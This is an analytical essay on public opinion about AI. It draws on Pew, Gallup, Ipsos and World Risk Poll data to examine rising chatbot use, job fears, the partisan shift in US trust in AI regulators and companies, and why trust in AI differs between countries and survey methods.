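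In the summer of 2024, 33% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one. Gottfried and colleagues had changed the question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they use one. The older wording counts people who tried one once and gave up, so the true rise may be larger than 16 points. ChatGPT use rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although the 2026 question was again slightly different. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November.

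Trust did not rise as much as use. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59%. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses rose 4 points over the period but was already falling by the end, when use was highest.

People who use AI often are less worried about it. In June 2025, 42% of those who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week. If using AI reassures people, concern should have fallen as use spread, but it did not.

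Even if using AI caused that whole gap, however, growing use would have had only a tiny effect on national concern. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans interacting with AI several times a day or more rose from 27% in December 2022 to 31% in June 2025, while the share in the least frequent group fell from 44% to 38%. If concern in each group had stayed at its 2025 level throughout, those shifts would have lowered the national figure by about one point, but it rose by 12 points. As with robots, the gap may also exist because people who dislike AI avoid it.

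Young adults are the clearest evidence that using AI doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable with it. Two thirds of under-30s use chatbots, more than in any other age group, and their concern about AI has also risen the most. They are divided on whether chatbots are good for them, with 25% saying chatbots help their creativity and 20% saying chatbots hurt it.

People also seem to judge their own chatbot separately from AI as a whole. In February 2026, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel more productive. Many of them must also be among the 40% who expect AI to harm society, or at least the undecided.

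Lack of interest, more than distrust, keeps the other half from using AI. Six in ten non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that it was a major reason, and fewer cited privacy or accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

### Is it about jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and that majority is growing. Pew Research Center reports that in June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Two years earlier, 64% expected fewer. Among Americans under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

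Gallup recorded an even faster change among young people. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Their trust in businesses also fell by a third that year. They had reason to be thinking about work. In April 2026, a few weeks before Gallup's interviews, Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions in one day and cited their investment in AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

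Job fears are probably the best single explanation for how young people's opinion of AI has changed over the last two years. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), Bentley professor Marco Marabelli says students and young professionals fear that companies will replace people with AI. He adds that young people care more about the electricity and water that data centres consume. The survey figures published with his comments don't test either idea.

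Job fears explain the other changes in opinion poorly. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce jobs stayed at 75%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% between 2024 and 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56% to 47%. Some of them may expect to retire before any job losses affect them, but people of that age were also close to retirement in 2023, when their concern was highest.

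Job loss is only one of Americans' worries about AI. In 2021, concerned people surveyed by Pew Research Center gave reasons that included lost jobs, privacy and the prospect of AI surpassing human skills. In June 2025, Pew asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, followed by the spread of false information (18%) and the difficulty of controlling AI (17%).

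### News and familiarity

The theory that familiarity improves opinion doesn't explain these figures, just as it didn't explain the trend in Europeans' views of robots. When the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell in 2024, Gallup senior partner Stephanie Marken said in a press release that the fall was linked to their growing familiarity with AI (PR Newswire, 2024). But between 2024 and 2026, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, and the share who said it does more harm than good went back up to 39%.

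Concern has not consistently risen as Americans have heard more about AI, either. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 33%, 40%, 47% and then 48% in 2026. Concern jumped with the first increase, then stayed level. If news drives these attitudes, its content must matter more than its volume, but these surveys did not record what respondents had read or watched.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 give no clear sign of a second jump. In September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), almost the same as the 63% who told Pew in February that it was advancing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry later in September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but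 Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found opinion improving at the start of October, with 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. One month's change in one poll is weak evidence, and it will take the next yearly surveys to settle which was right.

### Distrust of companies

In 2024, 55% of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 16% of those who thought it did more good than harm, according to Gallup. This correlation doesn't establish that distrust of companies causes fear of AI.

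The yearly figures for the country as a whole don't support the idea that lack of trust in businesses is the main reason for people's view of AI. If it were, the two should have moved at the same time. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell by 9 points, while trust in businesses rose by only 2. The next year trust rose by 8 points and the harm figure did not change. The two got worse together only in 2026.

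Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly may reflect how they feel about business in general rather than about AI. The share who thought businesses had a positive impact on people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, then fell to 61% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell by 4 points that year. Gallup's question about AI covers any business that uses it, so answers may depend as much on prices as on AI.

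Trust in the firms that build AI could differ, and Pew's question comes closer to measuring it because it mentions developing AI as well as using it. In 2024, Gallup asked which steps by businesses would most reduce people's concerns. Being open about how they use AI came first with 57%, and no other step got more than 34%. People chose these steps from a list, so the result is weak evidence that openness would raise trust.

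## How do Republicans and Democrats differ on AI, and how has that changed?

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats when Pew first asked in 2021. By June 2025 the parties were equally worried, and polls from the autumn of 2026 show Democrats much more worried than Republicans. Between 2024 and 2026 the parties also switched positions on whether they trust the government to regulate AI, and they came to disagree about the companies that build it.

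### Concern about the technology

Pew's question about concern and excitement gives the longest comparison of the two parties' views on AI. Its first figures by party are in Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, follow the parties to June 2025. The Republican figure for 2023 comes from Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.

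| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2021 and 2023. Both parties therefore contributed almost equally to the sudden national rise in 2023, which happened under a Democratic president.

It is harder to say why Republicans started out more concerned, but education explains little of it. In 2021, 40% of people without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of those with one. Even if Democrats were 20 points more likely to hold a degree, that would account for less than 2 points (0.2 × 8) of the 14-point gap between the parties.

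Social media is a more likely explanation. In the same Pew Research Center survey, Republicans took a much more negative view than Democrats of the programs that social media companies use to find false information on their sites. Most adults thought these programs were probably censoring political views. AI may have reminded many Republicans of software that took down posts they agreed with.

After 2023, Republican concern about AI fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. Both changes exceed the margin of error, which is roughly 3 points for a change within one party because each party makes up about half of Pew's sample.

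Age can't explain the change, even though younger voters lean Democratic and young people have become more anxious about AI (Axios, 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell most among people aged 50 to 64, but by no more than 7 points, which is less than it fell among Republicans. Concern rose only among people under 30, by 5 points. Most Democrats are older than that, so Democrats over 30 must have grown more worried while other people over 30 grew less so.

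Some of the change may come from people switching parties. If a tenth of Republicans in 2025 were new to the party, and were 30 points less concerned than the rest of the party, they would account for 3 of the 9 points.

In 2025 the two parties also gave similar answers to more specific questions. In a poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 29% of each party thought it would make them more productive.

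### Democrats become the more worried party

That balance did not last. Four later polls all show Republicans more at ease with AI than Democrats. They were conducted by the progressive polling project Navigator Research (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025); the Harris Poll with Axios; YouGov; and the Associated Press and NORC (reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

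| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | Favourable minus unfavourable view of AI | +17 | +2 |
| Axios, spring 2026 | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% |
| Fortune, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three quarters |

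None of these polls repeats Pew's question, so the table doesn't show one gap growing from month to month. YouGov's figures count only people who chose the strongest answer, "very serious", and the parties can differ in how strongly they hold a view they share. Still, all four polls found a gap in the same direction, despite using different samples and wording. The gap of about 25 points on the speed of AI is also nearly twice the largest Republican lead in concern that Pew recorded.

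### Confidence in government and companies

Confidence in institutions changed faster. Gottfried and colleagues compared the shares with little or no confidence in August 2024, under President Biden, and in February 2026, under President Trump:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
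| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The national figure for companies was 59% in both years, but Republicans had gained confidence and Democrats had lost about as much. Two years earlier, the parties had given almost identical answers about companies.

Those 2024 answers weaken the idea that Republicans disliked AI because they thought technology companies were hostile to them. If that had still been true in August 2024, Republicans should have had less confidence in the companies than Democrats. The resentment of 2021 may have faded by then, or it may have been more about social media firms than AI developers.

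Confidence in government probably changed quickly. In a Pew survey from March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, Anderson and Bishop found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans did not trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap was already 18 points, compared with 13 in February 2026.

Levels of trust in these surveys aren't comparable, because one asked about trust in "the U.S." and the other about confidence in the government. Distrust was about 20 points higher in both parties on the second question, which could be due to the wording or the year between the surveys. The gap between the parties is safer to compare, because a change in wording would distort it only if it affected Republicans and Democrats differently.

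### Separating shared change from partisan change

A simple calculation separates what moved the whole country from what moved the parties apart. If Republicans' answers change by *R* points and Democrats' by *D* points, then

shared change = (*R* + *D*) / 2

partisan change = (*D* − *R*) / 2

The shared change is the average of the two parties' changes. The partisan change is how far each party's change is from that average, one above it and the other below. Lack of confidence in the government changed by −9 among Republicans (*R*) and +20 among Democrats (*D*), so the shared change is +5.5 and the partisan change is 14.5.

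| Question | Period | Shared change | Partisan change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021–2023 | +14.5 | 0.5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023–2025 | −2 | 7 |
| Little or no confidence in companies | 2024–2026 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Little or no confidence in government | 2024–2026 | +5.5 | 14.5 |

The shared changes closely match the national figures, as expected when the parties are similar in size. The partisan change in opinion after 2023 is about twice as large for the government as for the companies or the technology.

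The calculation can't identify causes. It counts as partisan anything that moved the parties apart, including people switching sides.

### Do people follow their party?

Party cues, the signals from party leaders that supporters use to form their own views, could have affected opinion of AI in two ways. Republicans may trust the government to regulate AI because their party runs it, without having changed their minds about AI. The president's enthusiasm for AI may also lead Republicans to like the technology and Democrats to be suspicious of it. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans.

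The other explanation is that people changed their minds about the technology itself. Democrats may have seen more to dislike in it. In the Harris surveys, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. If so, the government received a larger share of the blame because people saw more dangers for it to control.

Answers about the government fit the first kind of cue well. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the European Union. If Democrats had lost confidence because AI had become too dangerous to regulate, they should have doubted other regulators too. The technology is the same in both places, so the difference must come from how people see the regulators.

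Control of the White House doesn't explain everything, though, and something besides party was lowering confidence in the government's ability to handle AI. Even with their own party in power, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government on this issue. Democrats lost more than twice as much confidence as Republicans gained, so national confidence fell.

It is harder to tell whether Trump's support for AI also changed opinion of the technology. The best evidence is about companies. In the Harris Poll's ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, was 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous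 weapons.

If Democrats had simply turned against AI, Anthropic should also have lost favour with them, since the two companies sell similar products. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that all the AI firms in the ranking, "with the exception of Anthropic", had shifted to the right. The partisan gap also widened for Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and X. Among the ten highest-rated companies, however, the average gap narrowed from 2.55 points to 2.3 in a year, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

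These gaps rest on small groups. The method notes published by Axios (2026) give a sample of about 325 raters per company, or perhaps 160 from each party. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be

1.96 × 20 × √(1/160 + 1/160) = 4.4 points

OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well above that, as would the difference between its gap and Anthropic's. The Harris Poll also changed its scoring in 2026, adding a measure of relevance and dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes. The change moved company scores by only 0.1 points on average, but the effect could have been larger for particular companies or parties.

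Anthropic's small partisan gap may also reflect who rated the company. Only people familiar with a company rated it, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults used Claude in February 2026, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. People who know a less famous company may judge it more on its products than on its politics.

The parties differ most over how fast AI should develop, an issue on which Trump has taken a side. Fortune reports that he has resisted calls from leaders of AI companies for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Most people in both parties support keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China as highly important. This pattern is consistent with Republicans taking their cue from Trump, but long-standing party differences over business and foreign rivals would produce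 a similar one.

It is less clear when concern changed. Anderson and Bishop describe Democrats' concern as having grown "steadily" since 2021, which implies that much of the increase came before Trump returned to office. His embrace of AI can't have caused that earlier increase, but it could have caused the more recent divergence between the parties, including the gaps in the autumn 2026 polls.

### What an experiment would have to vary

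An experiment could test whether Republicans and Democrats take their views on AI from party leaders. Researchers would show everyone the same statement about AI, attribute it at random to Trump, a Democratic leader or nobody, and compare the answers. Because chance would decide who saw which name, any difference between the groups would come from the name. Polls can't settle this because Republicans and Democrats differ in many ways besides whom they listen to.

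Two experiments come close to testing whether people adopt a party's position on AI policy, but they vary something else. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, to see whether people discount bad news about their own side.

The second, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. Participants first said what they expected AI to do, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to think about different sides of their identity, such as their economic position. The participants divided $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The experiment may show which identities affect people's priorities, but it does not name any politicians.

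A survey by a conservative-leaning research group, discussed below, compared statements from named people. But the statements differed in content as well as author, so respondents may have been reacting to what was said, who said it, or both.

### Divisions within the parties

Republican politicians disagree about AI more than the party's average figures suggest. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) described a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies. Business-friendly Republicans were more likely to oppose regulation, but Republican senators had opened an investigation into AI companies over child safety, and almost every senator had voted against a pause on state AI laws. A January 2026 brief by the Institute for Family Studies found that Republican proposals for federal rules differed significantly. Representative Jay Obernolte,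 who works closely with the industry, was reportedly in contact with the White House about a federal framework, while Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a large bill of her own.

Republican voters don't clearly side with the technology allies. In June 2025, half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 11% were more excited than concerned. More than half still lacked confidence in AI companies in 2026. In a separate survey by the Institute for Family Studies, Trump voters in Republican-leaning states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies and said they would oppose Republicans who pushed to speed up AI. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the populist Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, a prominent AI investor.

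The institute opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws, so it had a stake in these results. Answers about a hypothetical candidate are also weak evidence of how people will vote, because real candidates differ on much more than AI.

Some Republicans hold views on AI far from the president's. The 2024 election experiment included 1,477 respondents who, on average, rated the Republican Party 5.4 out of 7 and the Democratic Party 2.45. About 41% of them agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. Some had just read about deceptive uses of AI, which may have raised the figure.

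Democrats are divided too, but the polls show this mostly among voters. In the Navigator poll, their views of AI were almost evenly split between favourable and unfavourable. In the Harris surveys, 35% said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, while 40% expected it to damage their careers.

Independents don't always fall between the parties. In the Navigator poll they were the most negative group, with unfavourable views 8 points ahead of favourable ones. In YouGov's poll, 45% of independents called the risks very serious, a share between those of Republicans and Democrats. If party leaders were the main influence on opinion, independents should usually be in the middle. The Navigator result is only weak evidence against that idea, because people who avoid parties may distrust institutions of every kind.

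### Trusting neither party

Most voters don't trust either party more than the other on AI. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue and 25% trusted Republicans more, a difference within the poll's margin of error of 3.1 points. The other 52% either trusted neither or didn't know. Voters who have never thought about the issue may be easier to win over with a new slogan than those who have considered both parties and rejected them. Few voters in the poll ranked AI among their top issues, so many of the 52% probably hadn't thought about it.

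Ten months later, the Associated Press and NORC again found that few Americans saw either party as having an advantage on AI. 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, a far larger share than lean Democratic, which limits how much admiration for his policy can explain Republicans' growing ease with AI. The parties differ less on whether they want rules than on whether they trust the people who would write them. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in 2026 Democrats, independents and Republicans were about equally likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI.

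## Why is AI trusted more in some countries than in others?

Rankings of countries by trust in AI depend heavily on how pollsters reach people. In online surveys, people in emerging economies such as India and Indonesia are far more positive about AI than people in rich countries. When pollsters also interview people at home, most of that gap disappears, and the largest worldwide poll found poorer regions warier than rich ones. Some national differences remain with better sampling, and trust in government and expectations of economic gain explain part of them.

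### Four surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults, by telephone in 13 countries, at home in 10, and through a randomly recruited online panel in Australia. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. The last column below gives the share with at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

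| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Trust own country to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 54% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 70% |
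| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 46% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 55% |

Americans and Italians were the most concerned and South Koreans the least. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted entirely online between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped pay for the work. The survey found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 66% used AI regularly, according to *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. Melbourne Business School's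 *Media and Events* page reports that trust was highest in emerging economies and that Australians were the least likely of any nationality to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at 30%.

The polling company Ipsos also runs its yearly AI Monitor online. In the 2025 round, which covered 30 countries, 52% of respondents said AI products and services excited them and 53% said they made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so at least 5% must have reported both. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the most excited countries. In an earlier round, from late 2021, trust in companies that use AI varied widely between countries. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reports that 73% of people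 in Saudi Arabia and 68% in India trusted such companies, but only 35% in the United States and 34% in Canada and France.

The widest coverage comes from a poll that Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports interviews with 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, who were asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said help, 28% said harm, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know. South Koreans were the most positive, with 70% saying help and 15% harm. In Tanzania, 62% said harm, and Americans were almost evenly split, with 32% saying help and 34% harm. These figures are old, but they are the poll's newest on AI. The foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) includes the AI question in its lists for 2019 and 2021 but in neither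 of the two lists since.

### Are poorer countries more trusting?

Online surveys suggest that people in middle-income countries trust AI more than people in rich ones, but in Pew's data the two groups barely differ. On average, 32% of people in the nine middle-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI, against 36% in the 16 high-income ones. Many people in the middle-income countries gave no answer, which lowers the share counted as concerned. Among those who did answer, the averages are 35% and 37%. The share of all respondents who were mainly excited averaged 16% in both groups.

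Ipsos placed Indonesia among the countries most excited about AI. But when Pew interviewed Indonesians at home in the same year, 14% were more excited than concerned, slightly below the 25-country median.

The World Risk Poll found the opposite of the online surveys. In Northern and Western Europe, 48% said AI would mostly help and 27% said it would mostly harm. In Southern Asia the figures were 31% and 36%, and in Eastern Africa they were 22% and 51%.

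A large part of this disagreement must come from who takes an online survey. In 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that only 31% of people in Southern Asia had used the internet in the past month. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to help, compared with 28% of those without. An online poll misses the second group, and the size of the resulting error depends on how many people are offline and how different they are. If *c* is the share of the population online, then

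error = (1 − *c*) × (online answer − offline answer)

For Southern Asia this gives (1 − 0.31) × (44 − 28), or 11 points, assuming that the worldwide difference between people with and without access holds there. That would be a third of the 33-point gap between India and the United States in the 2021 Ipsos survey, though Ipsos asked a different question.

The formula also understates the problem, because people who join survey panels are not typical even of people online. In India, Brazil or South Africa they are likely to be more urban and more educated than the general population. Gillespie and colleagues checked for this and reported that respondents were more urban than the population in three countries and that people over 65 were somewhat underrepresented in eight. Even a sample that matches a country by age and region can leave out everyone who is offline.

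Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes how Gallup reaches people whom online surveys miss. In most countries, Gallup draws around 100 small areas at random and gives the interviewer a starting address in each. The interviewer turns right, counts households, and tries every third one up to three times. A computer then picks which member of the household to interview. This is slow and expensive, which is why there are far more online surveys than surveys like this.

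The online results still describe the people in emerging economies who are most likely to use AI now, and those people do seem keener on it than their counterparts in rich countries. But the results are a poor guide to what a whole country thinks.

Economic growth might matter more than income, since people whose lives have improved quickly may expect new technology to continue the trend. India and Indonesia fit this explanation, but Japan's economy has grown slowly for decades, and only 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited about AI.

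### Is the gap widening?

The surveys give only indirect evidence on why trust in AI differs between countries. Gillespie and colleagues had already surveyed 17 of their 47 countries in late 2022, but only four of those 17 (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) are emerging economies.

Since 2021, people have become warier of AI in most rich countries that have been surveyed repeatedly, including the United States and Switzerland. In Australia, 64% now say AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 12 percentage points more than in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Ratings of "robots and AI" have also fallen in the European Union.

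The Ipsos series points in the other direction. Stanford HAI's yearly compilation, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many, but not all, of the 30 countries between 2022 and 2025. Some of that rise could be a real change in opinion, and some could come from changes in who joins online panels.

Public opinion of AI changed little between 2019 and 2021. In the countries that took part in both rounds of the World Risk Poll, the share expecting AI to help went from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%. Even in China, where enthusiasm was highest in 2019 according to the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance (2020), the share expecting harm rose only from 9% to 13%.

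Kenya and the United States seem to have switched places on worry about AI since 2021. That year, 57% of Kenyans expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with 34% of Americans. In 2025, 31% of Kenyans were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans. The questions differ, so the percentages can't be compared across the two years, but wording alone is less likely to explain why the countries switched order. Growing American worry is the most likely reason for at least part of the reversal. If a gap between richer and poorer countries is opening, it is probably because people in rich countries have become more anxious.

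### Does a young population make a country more trusting?

In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people aged 50 and over were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The difference was 41 percentage points in Greece and 24 in Japan. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, so age could explain some of the variation in trust between countries.

Age differences can't explain much of the variation in concern about AI between countries. If people over 50 made up 25 percentage points more of the adult population in one country than in another, and were 20 points more concerned than younger adults, the older country would be only 5 points more concerned overall (0.25 × 20). The range across Pew's 25 countries is 34 points.

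Age alone does not explain the differences between countries. Among Americans under 35, 47% were more concerned than excited about AI, a higher share than among people over 50 in Japan (38%), Germany (35%) or Israel (29%). Japan and Germany have two of the oldest populations in the world, yet both are less worried than the 25-country median.

### Does exposure to AI make a country more trusting?

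Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard much more about AI. The correlation between a country's income per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

Within many countries, people who have heard more about AI are more positive about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Frequent internet users were also less worried in Greece, where 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

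Across countries, the relationship is slightly reversed. Countries where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to have more people who were more concerned than excited about it, with a correlation of 0.36. Leaving out people who gave no answer reduces the correlation to about 0.2. With 25 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so it is safest to conclude that awareness is almost no guide to which countries are worried.

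Individual answers suggest that people who have heard more about AI are less anxious about it, although country averages show the opposite pattern. Both patterns can hold at once because countries differ in many ways besides awareness. South Koreans and Mexicans, for example, had heard about equally little of AI, yet South Koreans were less than half as likely to be mainly concerned about it. Inferring individual behaviour from group averages is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy.

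Age may explain some of the pattern among individuals, since young Greeks are more than three times as likely as Greeks over 50 to have heard a lot about AI. Education can't explain all of it, because in the World Risk Poll people with internet access were more optimistic than those without it at every level of education. Among people with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of those in the group who had internet access.

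AI use is also too widespread to explain why some countries trust AI more than others. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year.

### Trust in government

People may worry less about AI if they believe it is competently overseen. In Pew's survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Countries with more of this trust tended to be less concerned about AI. The correlation was −0.51, which means that trust is associated with about 26% of the variation in concern. Without India, the correlation weakens to −0.42.

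That makes trust in government the best single predictor among those testable with Pew's data, though several countries don't fit. Most Australians (65%) and Canadians (64%) trust their countries to regulate AI, but people in both countries are still among the most worried. Fewer than half of people in Nigeria and Japan trust theirs, yet both populations are among the least worried.

Individuals' answers show the same pattern as the averages. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of those mainly excited trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of those mainly concerned.

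But Greeks who were excited about AI also trusted the European Union more, by 62% to 30%, and excited Brazilians trusted the United States more, by 58% to 30%. Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern for China. If people were calm about AI because they had a good government, they should mainly trust that government. Their trust in foreign powers as well suggests that some people are more trusting of everything, or that people who expect little harm from AI think it will be easy to regulate.

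In most of the countries surveyed, as in the United States, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Measured trust may therefore change after an election even if the country's regulators have not.

Research on this question relies heavily on single-country studies. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 10.4% covered several countries, while 28.3% were about the United States. They conclude that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI. For example, someone who knows little about a diagnostic program may judge it by the hospital that uses it.

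### National ambitions

People may like AI more when they think their country will profit from it. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, the share of people who said AI would "mostly help" exceeded the share who said "mostly harm" by 55 points in South Korea, 49 in Japan, 43 in China and 39 in Germany. These margins were among the widest in the poll, and all four countries rank among the top ten for private investment in AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people in leading countries expect a share of the new wealth, while people in late-adopting countries see themselves as customers who will bear the disruption.

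Opinion is similarly split by occupation. In the 2019 round, 47% of business and government executives expected AI decision-making to mostly help, compared with 35% of workers in manufacturing and services, according to the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance. Even in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which have ambitious AI policies, people who had experienced discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm.

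Expecting to gain from AI matters more than leading its development. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those that most expect it to benefit their economies. Its examples are Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, none of which is a leading developer. This evidence is partly circular, since someone who likes AI for any reason will probably also expect it to be good for the economy.

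The United States is an exception. It led the world in AI investment alongside China, yet Americans in 2021 were no more likely to expect AI to help than to harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation points to religion as an explanation. Religion was an important part of daily life for 58% of Americans, compared with 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe. Among those Americans, 25% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of other Americans.

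Those figures make it possible to estimate how much religion explains. If only 31% of Americans found religion important, and the views of each group stayed the same, the share expecting AI to help would be

0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43 = 37%

In the United States, 32% of people expected AI to help, compared with 48% in Northern and Western Europe. Religion would account for about 5 of those 16 points, leaving most of the gap unexplained. Differences in schooling don't fully explain the link between religion and lower expectations of AI. Worldwide, among people with internet access and education beyond secondary school, 47% of those who found religion important expected AI to help, compared with 64% of those who didn't.

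### Can answers from different countries be compared?

High figures from China need particular care because the government promotes AI as a national project, and people may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger. Surveys are also constrained in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup was unable to ask its questions about discrimination. Since 2023 Gallup has used a web survey in China, which removes the interviewer but draws on volunteers, so the sample may not be representative. Caution can't fully explain Chinese optimism, because South Koreans and Japanese people gave even more positive answers in 2021 and had no such reason to hold back.

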